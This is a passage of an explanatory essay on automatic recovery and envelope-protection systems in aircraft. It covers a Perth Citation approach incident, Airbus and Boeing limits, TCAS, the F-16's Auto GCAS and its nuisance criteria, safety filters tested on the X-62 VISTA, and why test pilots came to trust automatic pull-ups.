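Unlike the Karachi crew, who had chosen to continue a bad approach, the crew of the Cessna 560 near Perth were trying to correct theirs. They were flying a patient and two medical staff to the city on the night of 13 August 2025. The captain set the altitude selector to 300 feet before the autopilot had levelled off at 3,000 feet or picked up the glideslope, so the autopilot continued the descent.

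Both pilots noticed that the aircraft had not levelled off. They started looking for the button that controlled the descent rate, but a lighting fault had changed how the row of buttons looked, and the first officer couldn't find the right one in the dark. The captain leaned in to help. While they searched, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began to bank left and descend faster, with neither pilot watching the instruments.

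The first alert, "caution terrain", sounded when the aircraft was 1,000 feet above the ground. Neither pilot remembered hearing it or seeing it on the displays. Five seconds after the alert, the captain re-engaged the autopilot. The first officer did not realise this and tried to fly against it by hand. "Terrain, terrain, pull up" sounded at 650 feet, 16 seconds after the caution. The captain later remembered this warning, but at the time was directing the first officer towards the glideslope. The captain took control at about 500 feet, and the aircraft was climbing 18 seconds after the "pull up" warning.

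Between the two alerts, the aircraft came 350 feet closer to the ground. At that rate, it would have hit the ground about 30 seconds after the second alert, so the crew used more than half of the time they had left. The prescribed escape was to climb away with the wings level, but the captain turned back towards the approach and reached 50 degrees of bank at low altitude. The crew then exceeded the airline's speed limit for a stabilised approach below 430 feet, and landed anyway.

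Air traffic control's own low-altitude alert appeared at the same moment as the first cockpit caution. The controller cancelled the sound and warned the crew only 35 seconds later, when the aircraft was already climbing. ATSB investigators traced the delay partly to nuisance alerts. In late 2023, the air traffic service had raised the alert's trigger height near Perth by about 30 feet, and after that almost every aircraft landing on that runway set it off. The service had introduced a fix two months before the incident, but the controller did not know about it.

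In Australian Flying's *Citation descends below glideslope on Perth night approach* (2026), Stuart Godley, the bureau's director of transport safety, describes EGPWS as a last line of defence that pilots should respond to immediately. The Perth pilots had more than 16,000 flying hours between them, and both had completed EGPWS training. The main argument for an automatic pull-up in a case like this is that, unlike a voice alert, it would not depend on the pilots having attention to spare. But it would also have had to deal with a first officer pulling on the controls and an autopilot that the captain had just re-engaged.

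### Hard limits and soft limits

Fly-by-wire aircraft can do more than warn the pilot because computers sit between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. On an Airbus, the pilot moves a sidestick, and the computers work out how to move the surfaces to produce the requested manoeuvre. In normal operation, the computers will not command a manoeuvre beyond hard limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the A320, these limits include 67 degrees of bank, 30 degrees of nose-up pitch, 15 degrees of nose-down pitch, and 2.5 g with the flaps retracted.

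The angle-of-attack limit matters most near the ground. As the aircraft slows towards the stall, the stick switches from commanding g to commanding angle of attack. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers keep the wing just short of the stall. An Airbus pilot who hears "pull up" can therefore pull all the way back and get close to the best climb the wing can provide, without judging where the stall is.

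Pilots cannot override these limits with extra force, but they can leave a protection by moving the stick away from the limit. If enough sensors or computers fail, the aircraft reverts to simpler control laws and loses the protections. Crews can also force this reversion by switching off certain computers, which they may need to do if a faulty sensor wrongly triggers a protection.

Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits, which a pilot who has a reason to go further can exceed by pushing or pulling harder. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank. As the aircraft approaches a stall, the control column shakes and becomes heavier, and the pilot cannot trim the extra force away. Pilots and engineers have argued for decades over which of the two designs is better.

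Some regional and business jets have a stick pusher. When the angle of attack reaches a set value close to the stall, a motor pushes the control column forward to lower the nose. The pilot can overpower it or disconnect it with a button.

None of this protected Flight 8303, although AAIB Pakistan found that its envelope protections remained active until the flight data recorder stopped. The nose reached 13.7 degrees below the horizon, past the 13 degrees at which the autopilot disconnects but short of the A320's 15-degree limit. High-speed protection is based on the maximum speed for the whole aircraft, which is well above the speed that damages extended flaps. Envelope protection can keep an aircraft flyable, but it doesn't check where the aircraft is going or whether it is ready to land, including whether the landing gear is down.

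### Thrust near the stall

Keeping the wing from stalling doesn't help for long if the engines are idling, because the aircraft keeps losing speed or height. Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft therefore have a function called alpha floor that adds thrust ("alpha" is the engineers' symbol for angle of attack). When the angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on the flap setting, alpha floor sets the engines to full go-around thrust, wherever the thrust levers are and even if the crew has turned the autothrust off. The pilot can stop it by pressing the autothrust disconnect button on the levers.

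On the A320, alpha floor does not work below 100 feet on a landing approach, because full thrust during the flare could ruin a normal landing. It is also unavailable in some degraded control laws. It controls only the engines, so the pilot still has to decide whether to climb away, and has to fly the aircraft while the thrust pushes the nose up.

Boeing's equivalent is the autothrottle wake-up on the 777 and 787. It engages the autothrottle if it is armed but inactive and the speed falls well below the normal minimum. The pilot can hold the thrust levers back or disconnect the autothrottle. The wake-up does not work when the autothrottle is in a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot last put them, as it was on Asiana 214.

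### Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to each aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two aircraft 6.25 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 25 seconds. TCAS first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the conflict continues, it issues a resolution advisory, usually with 15 to 35 seconds left, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that they don't send both crews in the same direction.

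On most airliners, the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and flies the instruction by hand. Airbus certified an automatic alternative on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other types. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, it stays on, changes mode and flies the required vertical speed. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot what to fly. The pilot can stop the automatic manoeuvre at any time by disconnecting the autopilot or taking over with the sidestick.

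This is the closest that airliners come to an automatic recovery in everyday service. It is also easier than a terrain escape. A typical advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, which passengers may barely notice, and a needless one does little harm. The pilots have also already given the autopilot control of the flight path, so it doesn't have to take control from them. An automatic terrain escape would need a far more violent manoeuvre, and it would often be most useful when a pilot was flying by hand.

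### Descending when the cabin loses pressure

At 40,000 feet, a pilot without oxygen may have only 15 to 20 seconds of useful consciousness. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus. The crew misread the warnings and passed out. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people aboard.

The Airbus A350 can make an emergency descent automatically when the cabin altitude is excessive, meaning that the cabin air is as thin as it would be high on a mountain. The crew first gets a warning and a short countdown in which to respond. If they don't, the autopilot starts a rapid descent to an altitude where people can breathe. A conscious pilot can cancel the descent by disconnecting the autopilot or selecting another mode. Several business jets have similar functions.

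The countdown distinguishes pilots who have passed out from pilots who are dealing with the problem. It works because cruising aircraft have seconds to spare and the descent is a routine manoeuvre. A countdown at 650 feet over the hills near Perth would have used up much of the time left to recover.

### Does any airliner go around by itself?

Manufacturers' and regulators' documents consistently leave the decision to go around or escape terrain with the pilot. The European overrun rule requires alerts and permits automatic braking, but does not mention an automatic go-around. The Cessna's flight manual tells the pilot to disconnect the autopilot before pulling up. On Airbus aircraft, the crew starts a go-around by pushing the thrust levers fully forward, and the autopilot, if engaged, then flies the climb. These documents don't cover every airliner in service, so an exception is possible.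 But a system that started either maneuver by itself would need its own certification, crew procedures and training, and would be hard for an airline to keep secret.

Even when the crew makes the decision, the automation can fly the go-around badly. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an A320 that was too high on its approach. The crew had selected a descent of 2,600 feet per minute to catch up with the glideslope, then went around with the autopilot on. As the aircraft neared the selected altitude of 3,000 feet, they raised the target to 5,000. This switched the autopilot to a mode that should have held the current climb rate. But the autopilot keeps a selected descent rate in memory for 45 seconds, and the earlier one was still there, so it lowered the nose and descended at 2,600 feet per minute with the engines at high thrust.

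The crew took 24 seconds from the start of the pitch-down to realise what was happening and take over, by which time the aircraft had dropped to 1,400 feet above the ground. Airbus had received reports of two such cases and has been changing the software to clear or ignore the old value. The first fix for go-arounds was certified on the A350 in December 2022. This crew had started the go-around themselves and knew that the aircraft should be climbing. Pilots who had not expected a go-around might take longer to notice that it was going wrong.

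## How does a fighter pull itself away from the ground?

Airline pilots must steer away from terrain themselves, but F-16s have done so automatically since 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system, Auto GCAS, to prevent controlled flight into terrain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots.

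The computer repeatedly calculates whether a recovery started at that moment would clear the ground, and it takes control only when almost no margin is left.

### From terrain map to pull-up

The first version, in the mid-1980s, measured height with a radar altimeter, so it had the same blind spot as GPWS. In 1992 the developers switched to a digital map of terrain heights. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes the design that entered service in 2014.

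The computer uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors to locate the jet on a terrain map. In straight flight, it scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the jet. In a turn, the fan shifts towards the turn, and in a steep dive, when the jet could pull out in any direction, the computer scans an octagon instead. It then divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a side-on profile of the ground ahead. The computer treats a peak near the edge of the fan as if it were directly in the jet's path, so the profile errs on the side of caution.

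Next, the computer predicts the path of a recovery. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* splits this path into a delay before the jet responds, the roll and 5 g pull, and the climb that follows. The prediction has to suit the jet's current condition. A version that flew in 1998 allowed for the fuel already burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's processing delay.

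Finally, the computer compares the predicted path with the terrain profile plus a buffer. If any part of the path touches the buffer, the computer commands a recovery.

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a 1998 demonstration flight, describes the recovery from the cockpit. About five seconds before the recovery, two arrowheads appeared on the pilot's display and began to move towards each other. If the pilot did nothing, they met and a voice called "Fly-up!" The jet then rolled towards wings level at 180 degrees per second. Once it had rolled past 90 degrees of bank, it began to pull up, with the load increasing by about 4 g per second.

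From a nose-low, inverted position, the jet first pushed rather than pulled to raise its nose toward the sky. On this flight, the push threw a data cartridge through the cover of its storage case and into the canopy. When the flight path pointed safely above the terrain, the voice said "You got it!" and the pilot had control again. If the jet was too slow to climb well, the voice called "Power! Power!" because only the pilot could move the throttle.

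### How much height a pull-up costs

Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), with its wings already level. In a pull-up at *n* g, the wings produce *n* times the aircraft's weight in lift. Gravity cancels about one of those, and the rest bends the flight path upwards into a curve of radius

*R* ≈ *V*² / *g*(*n* − 1) = 250² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,590 m.

By the time the jet is level, it has lost

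*R*(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 m.

The pull takes a little over three seconds. Before it starts, the jet loses 125 metres of height every second (250 × sin 30°), so a one-second delay raises the total loss from about 210 to 335 metres.

This calculation assumes constant speed, still air, flat ground and a pull that reaches 5 g instantly. It also assumes that gravity always acts directly against the lift, which makes very little difference here. The flight equations in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) account for the changing angle between the two forces and also give 210 metres.

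The instant pull is a worse assumption because, at 4 g per second, the load takes about a second to build up, which adds roughly 60 metres to the height lost. A jet that starts upside down also needs about a second to roll upright, though the pull can begin partway through the roll.

Speed and dive angle matter even more. Doubling the speed quadruples the height loss. By the same formula, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second loses about 25 metres while recovering from a 10-degree dive and about 800 from a 60-degree dive. A trigger at one fixed height would therefore act too late in steep dives or far too early in shallow ones. A 1990 patent, *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, avoids this by setting the trigger height according to the height the aircraft would lose during recovery.

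The unconscious student's F-16 in Arizona lost nearly 4,400 feet (about 1,340 metres) after its recovery began. It was flying about a third faster than the jet in the example and diving much more steeply. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) reports that it fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

### Late enough for the pilot, early enough for the aircraft

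Fighter pilots routinely dive at the ground, for instance to drop bombs, so a recovery that starts too early will often interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway.

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic pull-up, because the pilot needs time to react. If that takes two seconds in the example dive, the warning must come 250 metres higher. At that height, an attentive pilot may not have started to pull up yet, so many of the warnings will be unnecessary. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, name excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the systems of the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings.

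An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can begin after an attentive pilot would have pulled up but before a crash becomes unavoidable. To measure that gap, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated its timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers used the results to define a nuisance-free recovery as one that starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still avoid the ground.

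In the example dive, that last moment comes at about 210 metres, and 1.5 seconds earlier the jet is at about 400 metres. The computer has to act between those heights, and the buffer for errors has to fit there too.

The pilots in the 1995 study knew they were diving at the ground for a test, so their limits may not match those of a pilot chasing another jet through a valley. Limits also differ between people. In the 1998 demonstration, the test pilot would have waited perhaps two seconds longer than the journalist in the back seat before pulling up. Auto GCAS allows for this with a normal setting and a setting for very low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. During the 1998 demonstration flight, the pilot flew about 200 feet above mountainous desert at more than 500 knots, with the minimum height set to 50 feet, and had no nuisance recoveries. This is encouraging,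 but it was a single flight on a planned route.

Researchers now commonly describe a nuisance-free recovery as "timely and aggressive". Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, set this out as two conditions. Let *h*(*t*) be the aircraft's height at time *t*, *T*(*t*) the height of the terrain, and *b* the buffer. The recovery is timely if the smallest gap during it exactly equals the buffer:

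min |*h*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)| = *b*.

A recovery is aggressive if at least one control command, such as the pitch rate, stays at its maximum or minimum allowed value from the start of the recovery until the aircraft is closest to the ground.

A recovery has to be aggressive and pass close to the edge of the buffer. In the example dive, a gentle 2 g pull would lose about 850 metres. It could still pass at the edge of the buffer, but it would have to start five seconds earlier than a 5 g pull, while the pilot still had plenty of time. A 5 g pull started 1,000 metres above the ground would be aggressive but would clear flat ground by almost 800 metres.

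The two conditions give a designer a precise target, although errors in the map or the prediction mean that no real recovery will match the buffer exactly. Neither condition accounts for the pilot's intentions, so a recovery could meet both and still interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up. The 1.5-second limit is arguably a better measure of nuisance, because it is based on pilots' behaviour.

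### Preventing collisions comes last

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues explain that the system therefore becomes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

This order makes sense because Auto GCAS runs on every flight, and on almost all of them it should do nothing. Even a small chance of a harmful recovery on each of those flights could outweigh the lives saved on the few where the pilot needs help. Pilots are also likely to switch off a system that interferes too often.

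The rule against harm, as Airman Magazine describes it, bans manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the pilot or the aircraft, or that cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues list more specific requirements. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. The system must not start one while the jet is connected to a tanker for refuelling, or when its speed is too low or its angle of attack too high for a safe pull-up. If the jet is too slow, the system must alert the pilot that it cannot perform a recovery.

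Auto GCAS also turns itself off when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A fault in the inertial navigation system, for example, could make the computer roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Software monitors therefore check for components that have stopped sending regular signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. With these checks, the designers can keep the terrain map and some other parts in equipment with no backup, but the part that commands the controls must run on redundant flight-control hardware. The pilot loses the protection when a monitor finds a fault, because the designers preferred a missed activation to a false one.

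To avoid interfering, the system has to stay inactive while pilots fly low, use weapons or fly in close formation. It does not activate during landings. The pilot can turn it off or change the level of protection. The last requirement, preventing collisions, determines when the system acts and when it stops. It must end the recovery as soon as the jet will clear the terrain.

Letting the pilot interrupt a recovery can defeat its purpose. In early tests, pilots could override the automatic controls at any time by moving the stick. Skoog, then the test director, told a journalist that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction had lost the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but let the pilot pull harder. The pilot could still stop the recovery almost immediately by pressing a switch at the base of the stick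 or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, more than an accidental nudge would apply.

Older F-16s cannot run Auto GCAS without new hardware. Their flight-control computer is analogue, so it has no software to modify, and it limits how far the autopilot can move the controls. Griffin and colleagues designed a digital module for the spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant branches. The module adds the recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals and leaves the original circuits unchanged.

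### What happens when the wheels come down

Auto GCAS goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. Otherwise, the prediction that works well in a dive would find a conflict with the terrain on every normal landing, when the pilot intends to reach the ground.

Several F-16 operators also asked for protection during landing. Griffin and colleagues report that most past accidents with the landing gear down involved a failure to stay on the correct approach path. The developers studied a version that would check whether the jet was lined up with the runway and go around if it was not, but concluded that it would be difficult to build and could easily cause nuisance recoveries. They instead proposed helping the pilot land, with cues on the display, automatic control of the flight path, or a fully automatic landing.

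Auto GCAS's success in service is not evidence that an aircraft can safely abandon a bad approach by itself. Its developers considered almost exactly that function and decided against it. The manoeuvre would also have to be different, because an aircraft at 1.3 times its stall speed can pull only about 1.7 g before it stalls, and Auto GCAS does not control the throttle.

### Trusting the backup instead of the pilot

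Engineers call the general design run-time assurance. A simple, trusted monitor watches the main controller and switches to a safe backup when a limit is near. In Auto GCAS, the main controller is the pilot, the monitor is the comparison with the terrain, and the backup is the roll and pull-up.

The main advantage of run-time assurance is that engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe. Nobody can prove that a pilot will never fly into the ground. Many complex computer controllers, including neural networks, can't be proven safe either, and Hobbs and colleagues hope to supervise them in the same way. They also warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

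The monitor has to distinguish between an aircraft that has not yet crashed and one that can still avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe. With braking deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall can still stop only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

No simple formula works for a fighter above mountains, so the computer has to simulate the recovery and check whether it stays clear of the ground, as Auto GCAS does. The check is only as accurate as the map and the model of the aircraft.

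The F-16 has a single backup manoeuvre, so engineers can test it thoroughly in advance and pilots recognise it from their training. A related system that prevents collisions between fighters chooses from nine. Experimental designs for cargo aircraft include at least three, probably because a heavy aircraft can't always climb over the terrain ahead and may need to turn. With several options, the computer can wait to take control until only one still works. This reduces nuisance activations but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre goes wrong.

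### A switch or a filter

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control until the last moment, then takes over until the danger has passed. A safety filter instead adjusts the pilot's commands continuously as the aircraft nears a limit. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a measure of safety that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter restricts how quickly that measure can fall.

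Take a minimum altitude, and let *h* be the height above it. A simple rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

so the descent rate can never exceed *k* times the remaining height. If *k* is 0.25 per second, a jet 500 metres above the floor may descend at up to 125 metres per second. At 100 metres the limit is 25 metres per second, and at the floor it is zero. If the pilot's command obeys the rule, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it usually substitutes the closest command that does. Real designs are more complicated, partly because the stick does not control the descent rate directly.

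A filter like this acts more smoothly than a switch, but earlier. If the floor is the ground, the filter would begin to restrict the example dive at 500 metres, above the 400 metres at which the 1.5-second limit begins. Raising *k* would delay the intervention, but above about 0.28 the filter would require more than 5 g. By Auto GCAS's standard, this simple filter would be a nuisance at any value of *k*.

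Altunkaya and Özkol tried to combine a filter with a late, hard pull-up. Their design adjusts how sharply the filter acts based on pitch, bank and airspeed, and a second filter keeps the commands within the aircraft's limits. The design does not need to simulate the recovery path during flight, which saves computing time. In simulations of an F-16, it prevented a crash in 849 of 850 random dives, with no nuisance activations by the paper's definition. This shows that a filter can act late enough in a simulator, but the design has not yet been tested with the faulty sensors and map errors of a real flight.

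### The VISTA flights

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test flight-control software. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights, often trying to break the limits the filter enforced.

Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

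command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

Like Auto GCAS, this system predicts where the backup would take the aircraft. It uses the predicted margin to set λ, the backup's share of the command. At λ = 0.25, for example, three-quarters of the command still comes from the pilot. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises smoothly, reaching 1 at the edge of the safe region.

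In one test, the team set an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to push through both, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew towards a virtual boundary and tried for about 25 seconds to roll across it, but the aircraft kept flying alongside it. When the pilot turned away from a limit, he or she quickly regained full control.

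Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits in every test. The load on the aircraft sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded less simply than the modeled ones. These overshoots were harmless in these tests, but they show why a real system needs a margin. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

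The tests also showed a tradeoff between smooth flight and pilot control. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would have reduced this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control. The guardrails also began to act quite far above the floor, which Singletary and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

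These were planned tests with thousands of feet beneath the floor, so they are weak evidence of how Guardrails would perform over real mountains. Guardrails also did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. At 20,000 feet, a pilot can regain speed by lowering the nose, but an aircraft on final approach has very little height to lose.

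## Have automatic recoveries saved lives, and why did pilots accept them?

Automatic recoveries have almost certainly saved fighter pilots' lives. By April 2022, the US Air Force Safety Center credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s since September 2014, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin also gives 12 aircraft, but 13 pilots, so one jet must have had two pilots aboard.

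Other published totals are older. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reported four pilots saved in 2016. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, a total that presumably dates from between July 2020 and April 2022. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still quotes the 2022 total, which may now be too low.

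The F-16 totals leave out the F-22, whose version of the system works differently. The Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts only the 2020 event, over Alaska. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* attributes the disagreement partly to different conclusions within the Defense Department.

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. Asia Times reported in 2020 that the Air Force's version, the F-35A, had no saves yet, and the April 2022 total includes no F-35s. The F-35 programme office estimates that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life.

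### What counts as a save

An automatic recovery counts as a save if it prevented a crash, so reviewers must judge what the pilot would have done without it. The Safety Center can take up to three months to review a possible save, according to Asia Times.

The case of the unconscious student over Arizona in May 2016, a visiting foreign air force pilot, is easy to judge. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, calls it the fourth confirmed save, and the recording from the jet's head-up display shows the dive and the recovery. The jet was falling at more than 900 feet per second and had 4,370 feet left at the bottom of the dive, so starting the pull five seconds later would have used up that margin.

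The Aviationist reports that a blackout from high g lasts 12 seconds on average, and that the pilot then needs another 15 seconds to recover fully. The student came round during the pull, but would probably have been too dazed to recognise the dive, roll upright and pull out in time. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that the student and instructor later visited the NASA engineers who had worked on the system, and that both said one of them would be dead without it.

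The F-22 event of March 2021 is harder to judge. The Safety Center counts it as a save, but Lockheed Martin does not. The pilot was practising dogfighting over the Pacific, lost sight of the other aircraft, and dived by accident while looking for it. EurAsian Times reports that the system took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees below the horizon and the jet flying at 800 miles per hour, and that the jet came within 1,730 feet of the water. At that speed and angle it was descending at roughly 785 feet per second, so the recovery could have begun a little over two seconds later and still cleared the water. A pilot who looked back at the instruments within those two seconds might have pulled out without help.

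### What the count leaves out

The published totals count only successes. To measure how much safer Auto GCAS has made the F-16, you would have to compare ground collision rates for jets with and without it, over similar kinds of flying. Kevin Price, a fighter expert at the Air Force Research Laboratory and a retired F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s that carry it. If he is right, the drop in collisions is better evidence than any count of saves, but he gives no rates.

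The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That number comes from applying the design to past accidents, not from its performance in service.

Some evidence suggests that warnings alone had stopped helping. A Defense Department analysis from 2005 and 2006 found that fighters and attack aircraft were still flying into the ground at the same rate, despite the addition of many ground warning systems (described in Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*).

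Auto GCAS does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which the laboratory says cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. A combined system that prevents collisions both with the ground and between aircraft passed its flight tests in 2017, but the Air Force lacked a suitable data link for the jets to share their positions.

In 2001 a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died when their F-16, which had no automatic recovery system, flew into the ground. The commander of George's old squadron told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

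The largest gap in the public record is data on unwanted activations. Airman Magazine reports that the final test programme, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. The true failure rate under those conditions is therefore probably below about 1 in 550. But test pilots triggered those recoveries on purpose, so the results are little help in estimating how often the system interrupts a pilot who doesn't need it. In 2016, two years after the system entered service, Air Force testers were still working on fixes for issues that had come up in the field. Air & Space Forces Magazine does not specify whether these included needless recoveries.

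### The same idea in an older jet

The Marine Corps wanted similar protection for its older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing F-16 pilots survive. The Navy and Marine Corps had lost several F/A-18s between 2010 and 2016. Their solution, the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), builds on a warning system the Hornet already had. ATAWS first warns the pilot with sounds and symbols. If the pilot doesn't respond, it levels the wings, pulls up, and returns control at a safe altitude.

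Two Navy squadrons tested ATAWS on 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, according to *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* by NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft procurement command. One squadron made 32 flights to check how the system's logic responded to different dives and recoveries. The other made 16 over flat desert and mountains to look for needless warnings and recoveries. Together they then made 16 full-performance flights over seven weeks, with high-g manoeuvres and shallow strafing runs. The flights covered 177 planned combinations of conditions. NAVAIR reports that the system matched or beat its computer model's predictions, with only minor anomalies that required no design changes.

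These results are better evidence that the model of the recovery is accurate than that unwanted recoveries are rare. NAVAIR did not publish the number of unwanted recoveries. Even if there were none on the 16 nuisance flights, the true rate could be as high as one flight in six. It is probably far lower, because the testers chose demanding conditions and could use the simulator as well, but 16 flights are too few to show that.

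ATAWS controls pitch and roll but not thrust, because older Hornets have manual throttles that the computer cannot move. A fast jet can manage without extra thrust for a while by trading speed for height. Ignoring drag, an aircraft that slows from *v*₁ to *v*₂ can climb by

(*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 2*g*.

A jet that slows from 250 to 150 metres per second could gain up to about 2,040 metres of altitude, while one that slows from 100 to 75 could gain only about 220. The lack of throttle control therefore matters little in a fast dive but a great deal at low speed. According to Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, the Marines mainly wanted the automatic pull-up to give an incapacitated pilot a few more seconds to recover.

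NAVAIR expected to start fitting ATAWS to the fleet in early 2026. In April, Briggs (2026) still wrote in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that the rollout would begin later that year. The Marines have only about 125 legacy Hornets left and plan to retire them around the end of the decade (The War Zone, *USMC's Old F/A-18 Hornets To Get Drone-Swatting Laser-Guided Rockets*), so each month of delay shortens the time in which ATAWS could save lives.

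The newer Super Hornet is a much larger programme, with about 550 aircraft according to *New Facilities To Pump Out Upgraded F/A-18E/F Super Hornets* (Trevithick, 2026). The Navy's Super Hornet manager, Captain David Kindley, received orders to pursue an automatic system in 2018. He expected the installation to be easy but the testing expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

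Progress was slow until November 2025, when the Navy began looking for software to connect the jet's digital map to its flight controls. By then a Growler, the electronic-warfare version of the Super Hornet, had crashed into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reports that the Navy requested $18 million for the work in its 2026 budget, and that Canada and Australia are also planning upgrades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* later reported that the Navy will begin installing the system. This version may also control the throttle, which is possible on the newer jets.

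### Why test pilots came to trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can only save lives if they leave it on. Shortly before it entered service, researchers from California State University, NASA and the Air Force studied how the people who had developed and tested the system viewed it.

For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. They also observed test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) examined why the same pilots trusted the system. To study the engineers' views, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 people and interviewed 12 of them.

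The pilots cared most about false alarms, and they accepted Auto GCAS largely because it did not interrupt them. Its developers achieved this by keeping every recovery within the last 1.5 seconds before a crash became unavoidable, a limit they call the nuisance budget. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground instead of time.

Niedober and colleagues point out that no useful warning can fit within that time, because even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react. By the same reasoning, ATAWS's warnings will sometimes be needless, even if its recoveries are not.

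Auto GCAS avoids the ground the way F-16 pilots are taught to, by rolling the wings level and pulling up hard, so pilots could recognise what the jet was doing and why. A gentler or more unusual manoeuvre might have cleared the ground equally well, but a surprised pilot would have found it harder to tell from a malfunction.

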